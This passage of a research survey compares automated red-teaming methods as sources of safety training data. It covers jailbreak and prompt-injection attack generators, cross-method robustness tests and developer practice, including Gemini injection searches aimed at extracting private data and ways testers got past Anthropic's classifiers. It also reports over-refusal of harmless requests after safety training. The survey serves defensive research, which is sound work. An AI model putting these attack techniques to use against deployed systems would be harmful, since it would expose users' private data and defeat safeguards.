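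### The cost in refusals

Repeated patching could also teach the target to refuse more and more harmless requests. The risk is especially high for Active Attacks because it trains the target only on refusals, and some of the prompts it collects are as harmless as the tetanus question. The trained target's scores changed little on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, but none of these tests measures over-refusal. In MART, the target's helpfulness score on the researchers' own set of ordinary questions fell by 3% to 4% between the first and fourth rounds, but those questions wouldn't show whether the target had become more likely to refuse harmless role play.

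Self-RedTeam rewards its attacker when the target refuses a benign request, which seems to keep refusals low in most cases. After self-play, Qwen2.5-14B failed to answer 3.1% of WildJailbreak's disguised benign requests, compared with 1.2% after training on fixed prompts and 0.8% before either kind of training. The Llama model failed more often. It did not answer 47.2% of these requests without the helpful examples and the private reasoning that each role writes before its answer. Restoring the reasoning reduced this to 14.8%, and adding the helpful examples reduced it to 6.4%.

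To limit over-refusal, Zheng and colleagues accept an update only if the new version stays within a set tolerance of the original model on both benign requests and instruction following. The next table compares ReSI with MAGIC, which trains an attacker and target against each other. The measures are the success rate of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack that ReSI didn't train on, and the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model didn't fully answer.

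| Target | X-Teaming, before | X-Teaming, MAGIC | X-Teaming, ReSI | Harmless, before | Harmless, MAGIC | Harmless, ReSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.5% | 17.0% | 17.0% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 1.2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 78.6% | 27.7% | 4.0% | 16.4% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.7% | 97.5% | 37.7% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| Safin-1 | 64.8% | – | 43.4% | 11.6% | – | 14.4% |

MAGIC's results varied widely. Qwen resisted X-Teaming as well after MAGIC training as after ReSI, but DeepSeek's resistance barely changed, and Ministral refused about four times as many harmless requests as before. ReSI did better partly because it could choose among several training methods and reject those that failed. ReSI also uses MAGIC as one of its three attack methods, so the comparison is better evidence about how to train on attacks than about which attacks to collect.

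ReSI's loop ended when no new candidate passed the tests. This happened after two accepted updates each for Qwen and Ministral, three for DeepSeek and one for Safin. Each candidate had to match the original model within the tolerance, not just the previous version, because otherwise a target could lose a little helpfulness in every round and still pass.

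## Training on one method's attacks and testing against another's

A target model that resists the attacks in its training data may have learned only to recognize those attacks. To check for this, researchers train several copies of the target, each on a different method's attacks, and then test every copy against every method's attacks. If the copy trained on method A's attacks resists method B's, but the copy trained on B's attacks remains vulnerable to A's, then A's attacks are probably the better training data.

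Three papers train models on one method's attacks and test them against another's, all using small models. Each uses roughly 1,000 prompts per method, paired with refusals. None of them includes WildTeaming or any other method that combines tactics at random, so they give only indirect evidence about random combination.

### Six copies of Gemma-2b-it

Lee and colleagues had six attackers write 1,024 prompts each for Gemma-2b-it (2024). They instructed the target to refuse every prompt, then trained six copies of it on the refusals, one copy per attacker. The copy trained on prompts from their full two-stage GFlowNet method was the most robust to the other reinforcement learning methods. None of the other copies could withstand the two-stage method's attacks. (The paper shows these results as a bar chart, without figures.)

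The other reinforcement learning methods were a weak test, though. REINFORCE wrote nearly the same prompt every time, so a copy could resist its attacks by learning to refuse that prompt. PPO with novelty rewards had found nothing that worked on Gemma-2b-it even before the safety training. The only other reinforcement learning attacker was the first stage of the same GFlowNet method.

The training sets also contained very different numbers of working attacks. At the success rates the attackers had reached on Gemma-2b-it, 1,024 prompts from each attacker would include about 870 working attacks for the two-stage method, 190 for an attacker prompted with examples, 40 for an attacker trained to imitate known harmful prompts, and none for PPO. This may explain part of the result, if working attacks make better training data than failed ones.

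### Four targets and six kinds of training

*Active Attacks* repeats the design on four target models: Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 (all 2024) and gemma-3-4b-it (2025). It reports the defence rate (the share of attack prompts that fail), averaged over six attackers and three runs.

The published average makes every copy look safer than it is, including the untrained one. Two of the six attackers, one prompted with examples and one trained to imitate known prompts, get no feedback from the target, and about 98% of their prompts fail even before any safety training. Each trained copy's average also includes the attacks it trained on. The middle column of the table therefore averages only the attackers trained by reinforcement learning, excluding the one whose attacks the copy trained on. The last column covers only prompts from Active Attacks.

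| Source of training attacks | All six attackers | Other trained attackers | Active Attacks prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained target) | 39.6% | 10.3% | 11.3% |
| Prompted with examples | 52.3% | 28.9% | 17.3% |
| Imitation of known prompts | 55.8% | 34.0% | 23.3% |
| REINFORCE | 81.5% | 63.6% | 45.0% |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 82.9% | 66.3% | 51.5% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% | 82.9% | 71.9% |
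| Active Attacks | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.6% (own attacks) |

The correction leaves the ranking unchanged and widens the gaps between methods. On these targets, attacks found with feedback were clearly better training data than prompts written without it, and patching the target during the search helped further. Adding patching to REINFORCE and to PPO with novelty rewards improved both methods.

The averages are less stable than they look. On gemma-3-4b-it, the GFlowNet-trained copy resisted 66.67% of PPO's attacks, with a standard deviation of 47.14 points over the three runs. Those figures are only possible if the copy resisted every PPO attack in two runs and none in the other. This would make sense if PPO's 1,024 prompts were all close variants of one idea, so that each run was in effect a single test.

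On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on GFlowNet's attacks, while GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy trained on Active Attacks. The ratio in the paper is about 440, but only about two of GFlowNet's 3,072 prompts (three sets of 1,024) succeeded, and a third success would have lowered the ratio to about 320. The 31.28% rate is more informative, though it also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 26 points.

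Prompts from Active Attacks may also have been a harder test. Four of its five attackers trained against a target that had already learned to refuse earlier attacks, so its prompts were partly selected for getting past safety training. The other methods' attackers trained only against the original target.

### Reusing the attacks on other models

Searching against a large model takes a lot of compute, so a developer might prefer to search against a small one and reuse the attacks. The researchers trained nine other models on the prompts collected against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, then tested them with the attacks that all six methods had found against that same small model. The table shows defence rates for four of the nine and an average over all nine.

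| Source of training attacks | Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | Llama-3.2-3B (2024) | Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | gemma-3-27b (2025) | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with examples | 72.0% | 51.3% | 64.5% | 88.9% | 75.3% |
| Imitation of known prompts | 72.6% | 51.3% | 64.2% | 89.9% | 75.6% |
| REINFORCE | 66.5% | 45.2% | 70.7% | 90.9% | 72.7% |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 67.9% | 46.8% | 85.6% | 90.8% | 74.4% |
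| GFlowNet | 64.7% | 56.2% | 99.7% | 88.7% | 76.6% |
| Active Attacks | 97.5% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.6% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning no longer has an advantage. On Qwen2.5-7B, prompts written without feedback gave a defence rate of about 72%, while the three ordinary reinforcement learning methods gave 65% to 68%. The order was reversed on Llama-3.1-8B, where prompts written without feedback gave 64% and the others gave 71% to nearly 100%. Over all nine models, the first five rows are within four points of one another. GFlowNet is slightly ahead of the other four, but without Llama-3.1-8B it falls behind both kinds of prompts written without feedback.

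Most of these small differences are probably noise. On Qwen2.5-7B, the standard deviation between runs was 6 to 14 points for the first five rows. Active Attacks leads by 22 points or more on average, which is much too large to dismiss as noise, and its results hardly varied between runs.

A plausible explanation is that ordinary reinforcement learning finds a weakness in one model and generates hundreds of prompts about it. Those prompts help repair that model but are of little use for a model without the same weakness. Active Attacks covers more kinds of harm, so its data is more likely to include prompts that help repair each new model. This fits the evidence from 150 small models that identically trained models can have different worst weaknesses.

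The transfer table doesn't include untrained versions of the nine models, so it can't show how much any of the data helped. Five very different training sets left gemma-3-27b at 89% to 91%, which may be close to its level before training.

### Rainbow Teaming's data against Stable-GFlowNet

Kwon and colleagues trained four copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, each on attacks from one method: GFlowNet, Rainbow Teaming, their own Stable-GFlowNet, or Jailbreak-R1 (2025). Jailbreak-R1 is an 8-billion-parameter attacker that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning across eight models. Kwon and colleagues ran it as published, without training it on this target. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better.

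| Attacker | Untrained target | Trained on GFlowNet | Trained on Jailbreak-R1 | Trained on Rainbow Teaming | Trained on Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 0.03% | 0% | 0.03% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 4.7% | 19.9% | 64.1% | 0.03% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 22.5% | 56.3% | 83.2% | 0.8% |

Against the copy trained on Rainbow Teaming's attacks, 83% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded, only slightly below the 93% that succeeded against the untrained target. Nearly all attacks failed against the copy trained on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks. Kwon and colleagues attribute Rainbow Teaming's poor attack results to its fixed grid of topics and styles. The grid could also limit the variety of its prompts as training data.

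The number of different attacks in the training set may matter as much. When a method had few successful attacks, the researchers duplicated them until the set had about 900. Jailbreak-R1 had about 75 successes, so each would appear about 12 times. Stable-GFlowNet's set had more than 900 separate successes. The paper gives two conflicting figures for Rainbow Teaming. If the lower one is right, its set had 38 different attacks, each repeated about 24 times, and the method performed far below its usual level.

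The variety of the training attacks doesn't predict the results. GFlowNet's successes formed only about 18 clusters, compared with about 75 for Jailbreak-R1 and 33 for Rainbow Teaming, yet its data gave by far the best protection of the three against Stable-GFlowNet. The two GFlowNet methods start from the same small attacker model and learn from the same judge, so they probably produce similar prompts. If so, similarity to the test attacks mattered more than the number of clusters, which makes results harder to interpret in any cross-method test where most of the attackers are closely related.

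In the first row, PPO's success rate fell from 92% to almost nothing whichever attacks the copy had trained on. All four training sets also included the known harmful prompts that the researchers had used to prepare the attacker, and these may have been enough to block PPO. A fifth copy trained only on those prompts would have shown whether they were, but the paper doesn't report one.

### What the attackers without feedback leave out

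The two methods that ignored results supplied the worst training data in the main *Active Attacks* test, but neither combines tactics. One shows the attacker model five harmful prompts from public collections and asks for another, and the other trains it to imitate such prompts. Most of their prompts are plain requests, which these targets already refuse. In WildTeaming's experiments, plain requests were a poor substitute for disguised ones in training, so we can't infer from either baseline how WildTeaming's randomly combined attacks would have done.

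The methods also tried very different numbers of prompts. Lee and colleagues trained their GFlowNet for 5,000 steps with 128 prompts per step, about half of them new, so the search tried roughly 320,000 prompts and collected five answers to each. *Active Attacks* uses the same number of steps and batch size, and gives all its reinforcement learning methods an equal number of queries. The attackers without feedback wrote 1,024 prompts for the training set. At a success rate of about 2%, only around 20 of those would have worked on the untrained target.

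Suppose the attacker prompted with examples had also written 320,000 prompts. At the same success rate, about 6,000 would have worked, and the researchers could have picked the 1,024 most varied for training. This would still use results, but only to sort finished prompts. None of the three papers includes this baseline, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the attacker learning and how much from discarding failed prompts.

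No published study seems to have trained copies of the same target model on randomly combined attacks and on attacks guided by earlier results, using equal numbers of prompts and queries for each method. The closest is Liang and colleagues' comparison of adaptive and uniform weights, which used one very small target model and a short list of components.

Giving both methods the same number of training prompts could also favour a different method than giving them the same number of queries. If both get 1,000 training prompts, a search that has made 320,000 attempts has a large advantage that the prompt count doesn't show. With 320,000 queries each, random composition can use them to find which of its attacks work, or skip them and use the computation for more prompts.

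### Harmless requests

A target that refused every prompt would have a defence rate of 100% against all attackers. The copies trained on Active Attacks come within a third of a percentage point of that on average, so it is important to know whether they also refuse harmless prompts.

None of the three papers tests models on harmless requests that resemble attacks. Lee and colleagues use the same kind of general tests as *Active Attacks*, and scores again changed little. Kwon and colleagues use only MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, where accuracy fell from 60.4% to 60.1–60.2%. They take this as a sign that the model doesn't refuse everything. That is reasonable, but exam questions don't resemble attacks, and a model could answer them normally while refusing any request that mentions a weapon or a home address.

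The attacks themselves give a more direct reason for concern, because some that count as successful on gemma-3-4b-it are requests a good assistant should answer. One is for a US senator's phone number, and the target starts to explain how to find the senator's official contact details. Another is about Spain's laws against attacking people. A copy can only get a perfect defence rate on prompts like these by refusing them or by giving an answer that the judge happens to accept. The researchers also limited the targets' answers to 30 tokens, so a judge often saw little more than the opening sentence.

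In the WildJailbreak experiments, a model trained only on harmful prompts refused more than half of the harmless prompts that resembled them, which suggests that this effect could be large. It may also differ between methods, because varied attacks cover more subjects, and a model that learns to refuse short questions about all of them would score well against every attacker in the table.

### Attacks from outside the comparison

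If a target is tested only with attacks from the methods being compared, its result depends on which methods were included. *MAGIC* (2026) avoids this by testing its targets with five established attacks (GCG, PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN and AutoDAN-Turbo) built from 320 plain HarmBench requests. Every attack that needs an attacker model uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024). In most comparisons with other defences, attacks succeeded least often against targets trained through MAGIC's contest between attacker and target. Llama 3.1 8B (2024) had little room for improvement because the original model already resisted well.

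In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) come closer to comparing training data on its own. They use reinforcement learning to train an attacker to rewrite harmful requests, without showing it any jailbreak templates. The reward multiplies a score for getting past the target by a score for keeping the original intent, so a rewrite that becomes harmless gets no reward. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) on about 800 successful rewrites, along with plain harmful requests and ordinary helpful answers.

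They tested the target with PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, persuasion attacks and translation into less common languages, none of which had been used to generate training data. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which gives a refusal 0 and other answers up to 1 depending on how specific and convincing they are. The average score fell by 43.2%. When they used the same training procedure with a single fixed family of attacks, the target did not generalise in this way. Because the procedure was the same, this result is better evidence about the choice of attacks than a comparison between whole systems would be.

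It favours broad exploration over one narrow method, but a single family poorly represents random composition, which mixes many tactics. The improvement was also uneven. PAIR's score fell by only 20% to 28%, probably because PAIR rewrites its prompts in response to refusals. On one of the two test sets, the score for translated requests rose from 0.040 to 0.115. Hand-written role-play templates still succeeded 27.8% of the time.

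Training made the target considerably less helpful. It refused none of 100 ordinary requests, which is the basis for the paper's claim of 0% false refusals. But its score on MT-Bench, the ten-point conversation test, dropped from 7.42 to 5.50. It also refused more of XSTest's harmless requests that sound dangerous, especially those involving fiction or role play, which are the framings the attacker had learned to use.

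### Does variety protect against new attacks?

All these methods are based on the assumption that training on more varied attacks makes a target more resistant to attacks it hasn't seen. Two studies from 2025 deliberately varied the attacks and reached different conclusions about how much the variety matters.

*TRIDENT* (2025) disguises one set of harmful requests in three ways. The first version rewrites every request in the past tense, the second uses ReNeLLM, an existing method that rewords requests and places them inside another task, and the third uses a mixture of tactics. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B (2024) on each version and tested each resulting model with past-tense requests and with requests assigned to a persona. The mixture produced the safest model. Because the underlying requests were the same, the gain must come from the tactics or from chance. The researchers add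 that tactics resemble one another, so training on some lowers the success of others. A mixture is more likely than a single tactic to contain something similar to the test attacks, which may explain most of the benefit of variety.

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) found a much weaker effect. They collected 2,949 harmful requests and put each one into 18 styles of attack taken from earlier work, plus two more that a language model wrote. This step, like random composition, ignores which attacks worked. They then kept only the prompts that drew an unsafe answer from the model they were about to train, which left between 2,153 and 6,410 per model. They trained each model to prefer a safe answer over its own unsafe one, then tested it on styles and topics that were absent from training.

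Attack success rates fell by 10% to 30%, and most of the drop came from the first 2,000 examples. The researchers then varied the number of attack styles from 1 to 12 and the number of topics from 1 to 6. More variety sometimes helped, but not significantly, and the amount of data had a stronger effect.

This doesn't show that thousands of tactics are no better than one. Twelve styles is a small range, and the training and test styles were partly related, since both included versions of ReNeLLM. Small benefits would also be easy to miss. When Chang and colleagues changed only the random seed of the safety training, their 1-billion-parameter models' refusal rate on disguised harmful prompts varied with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Two models trained on identical data could therefore differ by nearly 6 points by chance. Using a different training run for the base model added further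 variation, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

The experiment shows that training on a cheap combination of known requests and known styles, filtered once to keep the prompts the target model failed on, can protect against styles outside the training data. The largest training runs in the main experiments cost about $3 for the 8-billion-parameter model and $20 for the 72-billion-parameter one. The filter uses the target's results, but the prompt generator doesn't learn from them, so this method is close to the baseline missing from the cross-method tests.

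Training on more data eventually made some models refuse more harmless prompts. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues measured this on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look toxic. With up to about 6,500 training examples, refusal rates stayed fairly stable for three of the four models, but Llama-3.1-70B (2024) refused more than 20% of the prompts after close to 4,000 examples. Llama-3.1-8B, when trained on 50,000 examples, refused up to 35% of the standard set and 70% of the hard one. Qwen-2.5-72B (2024) had a stable refusal rate even with 100,000 examples.

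They nevertheless advise against mixing harmless requests into the training data, while WildTeaming's experiments suggest including them. The training methods differ, and a model may need fewer harmless examples when it learns to prefer one answer over another than when it learns to imitate refusals. But the Llama results make the advice hard to follow without checking each model, because the same data that left one model's refusals unchanged made another refuse most of a set of harmless prompts.

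## How AI developers generate attacks for their own models

Most of the experiments so far used small open models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also generate attacks to protect their own products, and their papers and announcements describe some of the methods.

Much of the developers' work concerns indirect prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. A jailbreak, by contrast, comes from the user.

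### Goals first, then attacks

At OpenAI, Beutel and colleagues had a language model write a long, varied list of goals, then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to achieve them. The goals didn't have to work as attacks, so simple sampling was enough to produce them. For prompt injection, the researchers showed a model a few examples and asked for 200 more. For jailbreaks, they had a model extract a goal from each request in a public dataset.

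Each goal has its own yes-or-no test question, such as "Does this text contain the number 7?" Another language model answers the question, and its probability of "yes" is the reward. These separate tests make it possible to train an attacker for prompt injection. A general judge would not work there because the same answer can be right for one user's request and wrong for another's.

The attacker then makes several attempts at the same goal. It sees its earlier attempts and whether they worked, and its reward is a product:

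*R* = *R*_success × *R*_example × *R*_style × *R*_length

*R*_example applies only to the first attempt and keeps it close to a sample attack for that goal. *R*_style applies to later attempts and is based on 1 minus the similarity to the most similar earlier attempt. *R*_length penalises long prompts, because the attacker had learned to raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text.

To measure style, the researchers remove the part of each embedding that reflects the goals. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, the first for the goal and the second for the style. A bedtime story about the number 7 has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and a bedtime story about the number 8 has (−0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is −0.28, so they look very different. Removing the goal turns both into (0, 0.6), with a similarity of 1, so the attacker gets no credit for changing 7 to 8.

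### Did the goals keep the attacks varied?

The researchers trained attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5 (2022) to jailbreak GPT-4 Turbo (2023). The table gives averages over three training runs. Higher diversity scores mean more varied attacks, and the scores include failed attacks as well as successful ones.

| Attacker | Success rate per prompt | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
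| Prompted with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning with novelty rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, trained on single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, trained on several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with the style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning shows severe mode collapse, repeatedly generating similar attacks. The full method produced far more varied attacks, but its success rate was 17 percentage points lower. It also outperformed novelty rewards, although the success rate with novelty rewards varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 42 points) that the comparison on success means little.

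However, only 15% of attacks achieved their assigned goal when the attacker trained on single attempts, and only 3% did when it trained on several. The success reward averaged the score on the goal's own test with a general harm score, so an attack that scored 0.9 for harm and 0 for its goal still received a reward of 0.45. When the researchers tested the parts separately, keeping attacks close to the varied samples increased diversity more than the goal tests did, but they ran each version only once.

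The goals worked better for prompt injection, where the goal's own test was the only measure of success. The trained attackers succeeded 32% to 42% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker, and were nearly as diverse overall (0.20 to 0.21, compared with 0.23). The style reward made less difference here. Style diversity was 0.62 with the reward and 0.56 for the attacker trained on single attempts, a gap well within the variation between runs.

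Beutel and colleagues say the attacks could be used as training data, but they evaluated only the attacks and did not test whether training on them makes a model safer.

### Google: a few searched attacks, then thousands of variations

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had worked. They began with three kinds of search, each looking for a hidden instruction that makes Gemini send a user's private information to an attacker:

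- A version of TAP scores each instruction by how close Gemini's output comes to the command that would send the information.
- An actor-critic method has one model write instructions and another suggest improvements, based on the probability that Gemini will comply.
- Beam search adds random tokens to an instruction and keeps those that raise this probability.

Each search produces only a handful of successful attacks, so the researchers gave successful ones to a language model as examples and asked it to adapt them to new situations. This produced many thousands more, and the researchers kept only those that also worked. Variety comes partly from sampling the model's outputs and partly from the conversations around the attacks, which cover many tools, topics and types of private data.

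The safe answers carry out the user's request rather than refuse it. For example, if a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a hidden instruction, the model should write the summary and ignore the instruction. To get such answers, the researchers added a warning to the prompt and kept the responses that did what the user had asked. They then fine-tuned the model on these responses and also trained it further with reinforcement learning.

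The 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers then reran the searches against Gemini 2.5. The next table shows how often the best attack from each search extracted a passport number in test conversations. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, and both models are the smaller Flash versions (2025).

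| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell by 47 percentage points, but TAP still worked almost every time with the calendar, even though it had helped produce the training data. It also needed no more queries than before. Beam search nearly stopped working, perhaps because its strings of random tokens are easy to recognise.

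Shi and colleagues say that without the new searches they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. The contrast between 18% and 94.6% somewhat overstates the effect of adapting the attacks, because the lower figure covers a large collection of old attacks and the higher one covers only the best new attack. Gemini 2.5 also differs from 2.0 in more than its safety training. The researchers suspect its greater general ability made it easier to attack in natural language, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow hidden ones better.

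In the calendar test, a warning in the prompt reduced the success of attacks much more than training did. With the warning, TAP's success rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But the warning is an instruction not to reveal private information, which would be a problem for users who want the model to share their details with someone they trust.

### OpenAI: an attacker that rehearses

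OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker for Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that can click, type and send messages. OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning. Before committing to an attack, the attacker also gets feedback by sending a draft to a simulator, which returns the agent's reasoning and actions. It can revise and retry the draft several times.

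OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over attackers outside the company, who can't see this reasoning. A full record also helps with long tasks, where it's hard to tell which step went wrong from a verdict of failure alone. OpenAI reports attacks that led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, including strategies that its human testers had not found.

OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. This resembles the repeated patching in *Active Attacks*. OpenAI has already released one version trained this way to all Atlas users. It can also add tactics seen in real attacks, so the attacker's search doesn't have to supply all the variety. But OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement how the attacker avoids mode collapse, or how often a newly trained attacker succeeds against the updated agent. OpenAI expects attackers to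 keep adapting and says prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

### Anthropic: mostly composed data, for a separate classifier

In preliminary experiments at Anthropic for *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on successful attacks didn't reliably protect it in new settings, such as code instead of ordinary text. So they instead trained separate classifiers to check the model's inputs and outputs and block anything dangerous.

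The researchers start with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each kind. The researchers then translate them, paraphrase them, or apply known jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination. This resembles WildTeaming's random composition, and the variety comes from templates and sampling. The paper does not describe using attack results to choose the combinations.

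A smaller part of the data does use the results of earlier attacks. A language model writes new attacks from descriptions of known techniques, and the successful ones become examples for later attempts. When the researchers trained classifiers on all the successful attacks, the classifiers blocked too many harmless requests. Many of the attacks had produced harmful responses that didn't answer the original question, so the researchers kept only those that got a relevant answer and added about as many harmless questions on dangerous subjects. When the researchers use these attacks and questions, the two together generally make up less than 2% of the training samples, so the attacks account for about 1% or less.

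Classifiers whose composed training data included more kinds of transformation generally caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. In a test on 5,681 attacks that used techniques absent from the composed data, the classifiers cut the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) from 86% to below 5%. These attacks were fixed in advance, though some had been designed to get past classifiers.

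### What human attackers found

Anthropic also paid people to attack an early version of the system. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would work on nearly all of ten dangerous questions. Nobody got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical. A later version with different rules added only 0.38 percentage points to the model's refusal rate, but the participants had not attacked it.

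*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing revealed two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier couldn't recognize it. Anthropic responded mainly by redesigning the classifier to read each answer together with the prompt. The training data still came from the same kind of pipeline.

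The final version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), refused 0.05% of ordinary queries. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At the older design's rate, testers would find about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts on average, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence that the final version is safer.

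Paid testers may also miss attacks that determined experts can find. No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues list better training data from automated red-teaming as future work, so Anthropic evidently saw room in January 2026 for more training data informed by attack results.

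Anthropic's more recent models also rely on classifiers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after one jailbreak technique led to US export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is for a known technique, and Google's results show that such figures can be misleading about attacks adapted to the new defence. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak, but said that the classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses as a precaution.

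### What the companies don't disclose

Companies have a good reason to keep some details secret, since a full account of the training attacks would also show where the gaps in the training are. Sharma and colleagues say they left out parts of their method for this reason. Google's paper refers to "many thousands" of generated attacks without giving the exact number, and reports results for only two of the many tools Google tested. OpenAI's account of Atlas doesn't give success rates, the number of training attacks or any measure of their variety.

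Like the published studies, these documents don't report a comparison of composed and searched attacks as training data for the same model. Google and OpenAI may prefer search because of the problem they were working on as much as because of the quality of the data. A hidden instruction has to make an agent take a particular action, such as sending a passport number to a certain address, and unguided attempts rarely succeed (2% of the time in Beutel and colleagues' experiments).
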